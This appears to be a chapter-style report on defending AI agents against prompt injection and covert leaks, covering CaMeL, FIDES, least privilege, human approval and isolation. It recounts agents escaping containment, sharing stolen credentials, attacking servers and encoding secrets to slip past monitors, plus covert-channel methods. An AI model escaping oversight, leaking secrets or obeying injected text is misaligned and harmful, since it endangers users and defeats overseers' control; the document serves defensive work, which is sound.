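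Developers can also mark outside text as data, for instance by putting special symbols around it or adding a note that it contains no instructions. This works only if the model treats the marked text as data, and Lee and Tiwari's origin tags gave little protection on their own.

Some recent models resist planted instructions well. The most resistant ones in Guo and colleagues' tests followed instructions planted in files less than 3% of the time. But those tests used a fixed set of unsafe tasks, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it works. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

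### Where another agent's message should rank

A sensible default is to treat another agent's message as information, like a tool's output, and not as an order. This default doesn't suit a coordinator that divides up a user's job, because the other agents have to follow its instructions for the team to work. Those instructions should carry the user's authority, but only for the job the user set and only if no untrusted text influenced them. Otherwise, text on a web page could gain the user's authority by passing through the coordinator, as happened in Triedman and colleagues' attacks.

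*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels between agents. It keeps the data out of the part of the receiving agent's input that contains instructions. Telephone companies similarly stopped callers from controlling the network with whistled tones by moving control signals to a channel separate from the voice line.

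Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they meet "persuasive peers". This may work well, as did the short warning that stopped mind viruses in a chain of agents, but both defences rely on the model to make the right decision each time.

### Labels and checks

Information-flow control takes some decisions away from the model. It labels data by source and secrecy, and enforces in code what data with each label may influence or reach. *Flowsh* (2026) describes how the software labels each input, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call before running it.

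CaMeL, the system that multi-CaMeL extends, separates planning from handling data. It turns the user's request into a plan, a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Ben's address in some meeting notes and email Ben a report. Text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can supply a false address, so the interpreter checks where the address came from before sending the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

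*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it. When the model combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

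Before the agent acts, ordinary code applies two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- A message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it.

### A request for a private file

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to deal with a message from a supplier's agent. The agent says that an order is stuck and asks the assistant to send the supplier a payroll file that only Alice and her colleague Ben may read, and the assistant is completely fooled.

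Alice's request is trusted, and anyone may read it. The supplier's message is untrusted. It was addressed to both Alice and Ben, so they and the supplier may read it. Once the assistant has read the message, everything it writes is untrusted too. It then opens the file, which the rules permit because opening a file sends nothing out. Now the assistant holds both the message and the file, so the list of permitted readers shrinks to the people on both lists:

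{Alice, Ben, supplier} ∩ {Alice, Ben} = {Alice, Ben}

The assistant tries to send the file to the supplier, and the code blocks it for two separate reasons: untrusted text influenced the decision, and the supplier is not a permitted reader. Neither check depends on recognising an attack or understanding the message.

The two rules solve different problems, as the table shows by varying the recipient and the source of the request. In the table, Alice's own requests come before the assistant has read anything untrusted.

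| Request | Integrity rule | Secrecy rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent asks for the file to go to the supplier | Broken | Broken | Refused |
| Supplier's agent asks for the file to go to Ben | Broken | Met | Refused |
| Alice asks for the file to go to the supplier | Met | Broken | Refused |
| Alice asks for the file to go to Ben | Met | Met | Sent |

Integrity labels stop untrusted text from determining the assistant's actions, even when no private data is involved. Secrecy labels keep private data from reaching the wrong people, including when the request is genuine or the assistant makes a mistake. An operator could let Alice override the secrecy rule, because she may know what she is doing in the third row.

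The rules would make an ordinary agent nearly useless for the rest of the conversation, because a single untrusted email would block every later action that has consequences. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and write a summary into another variable. The main model can then send that summary to someone without reading it, so FIDES still treats the decision to send it as trusted.

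Sometimes the main model needs information from the email to choose its next step. The second model can then answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether the email contains a meeting request. An operator may decide to let the main model act on this answer, because the untrusted email has then influenced it by only one bit.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious tasks that an attacker tries to inject. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. An agent with no defence carried out 152 injected tasks across the tests. A defence that asked the model to give up any tools it wouldn't need cut this to 20, and FIDES with its checks switched on cut it to zero.

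The zero depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field where the benchmark places an attack. A company would have to work out for itself which fields to mark, and an attack could get through any field the company wrongly trusted.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
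|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. This is a large drop, but the checks account for less than a third of it. FIDES averaged only 61% even with its checks switched off, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with data it couldn't see. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less. Travel was also the only setting in which the checks didn't reduce an ordinary agent's completion rate, because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text.

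Better models won't completely remove the drawbacks of this defence. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill using the details on it, and the code can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from a false one that an attacker has planted. The company then has to block the task, trust the source or ask the user.

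### Leaks through wording and choices

Secrecy labels could have stopped the code that Dineen and colleagues' agents developed in the security-update game. The sender knew which connection was malicious, so every update it wrote would have carried that finding's secrecy label. The software would have blocked every update from reaching the customer's agent, without anyone having to detect the code.

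But the software would also have refused the harmless updates. The operator could have a second model write them from the public report alone, which would break the code because the wording could no longer depend on the secret finding. It would be easier to make an exception for the sender's updates once their content had been checked, but this would reopen the channel, because the sender could still choose between two permitted wordings according to the secret.

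Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data won't flow directly into what an outsider can see. An agent can still leak information through its choice of actions, because an outsider may learn something from which tools it uses, in what order and when. An agent that can visibly take any of four permitted actions can signal two bits with each choice, which is the size of the secret in each round of the security game. Preventing this completely would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

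The problem is older than language models. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts an example that the computer scientist Butler Lampson gave in 1973. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and blocks the program from sending any messages. The program's developer still sends the customer a bill, and the program can encode the data in small variations in the amount. The customer needs the bill, so they can't block it.

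### Permitted actions that go wrong

Labels also can't ensure that the agent picks the right one of its permitted actions. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to choose one of three suppliers, and the operator allows the second model to return one of their names. A supplier's website can't make the assistant send out a file, but it can still influence which name that model returns, through false claims or perhaps through the sort of irrelevant wording that swayed models in *Model Hypnosis*. The code permits all three names, so it won't block the choice.

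Restricting an answer to one bit limits how much an attacker can communicate, but not how much harm the answer can do. If the bit decides whether to approve a large payment, controlling it is enough for the attacker. Free-form answers can also be manipulated. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the second model to produce an empty summary, which the main model then passes on. They note that a stricter rule could require the content of a message to be trusted as well, but this would block any summary of untrusted emails.

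Costa and colleagues also assume that the user and the models are trustworthy. A model that has picked up a harmful trait in training may do damage while carrying out a genuine request, with no untrusted text for the labels to track. Limiting the harm from such a model requires restricting what it can do even when all its input is trusted.

### Fewer privileges and separate credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its job requires. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need the customer database, and one that checks the database may not need the internet. Two systems described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* apply the principle to data. AirGapAgent limits the private information that enters a conversation, and IsolateGPT keeps applications apart and controls what passes between them.

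Broad permissions leave a lot of room for misuse. If an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send private data in a plausible-looking email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore recommends combining such permissions with checks on where the data came from. Least privilege also works poorly against a group of agents that share their access, because together they can do whatever any one of them can.

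Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, can undo the separation between agents when agents share them. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for Artifactory, so they could build their first message board there without breaking into anything. Giving each agent its own credential, with access only to its own area, would have made this harder. It would also have let OpenAI trace activity to a particular agent and cut that agent off.

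Separate credentials would not have been enough, though. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, after the outage. On 8 July agents rebuilt the board by creating folders through requests that required no credential. Two days later, one of them posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that it had found on the public internet, and any agent that read the post could use them. A service can make stolen credentials less useful by also checking which machine a request comes from, but it has to check every route an agent can use to write to it.

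### Asking for approval

When an action is too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, the software can stop and ask a person to approve it. The person may then catch a biased choice that no label would flag, provided the request shows the actual action, including the recipient and the file, and not just the agent's description of it.

Human approval works badly if the agent asks for it too often. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of confirming requests and can be manipulated by attackers. A person is also unlikely to catch a code in an ordinary-looking message, for the same reason the monitor in the security game missed one.

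OpenAI tries to ask users fewer questions with a system called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permission and either blocks them or asks the user. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Those actions included attacks on another company's servers, so the test doesn't show how well auto-review would handle a harmful action that looks routine. The reviewer is also a language model, and agents that knew about it could try to persuade it.

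### Isolation between agents

Labels, permissions and approvals work only if the agent can't alter the software that enforces them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment by attacking the software meant to contain them. An agent with that ability might also switch off a check on its actions, so the check has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out a plan for several independent barriers, so that an agent that breaks through one should still be stopped by another. Risky code from models must run inside virtual machines, simulated computers that separate it from the real one underneath. Two separate sets of network controls surround these machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services such as Artifactory so that agents can't use them to get around the barriers. The most dangerous jobs are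 not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts it if the system fails. A fast shutdown helps only if staff decide to use it, and in June they did not. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

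Even strong isolation may not completely stop agents from communicating. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that agents assigned to test the new barriers could still exchange information between separate virtual machines.

Lampson suggested limiting how much such channels can carry, since closing all of them may be impractical. Pinheiro describes an experiment in which two unconnected computers communicated through heat at up to eight bits an hour, a rate at which "sell at noon" would take 12 hours. Agents limited to a channel that slow could not have shared the code and files they exchanged on the message board, but they could still have told a willing partner when to start.
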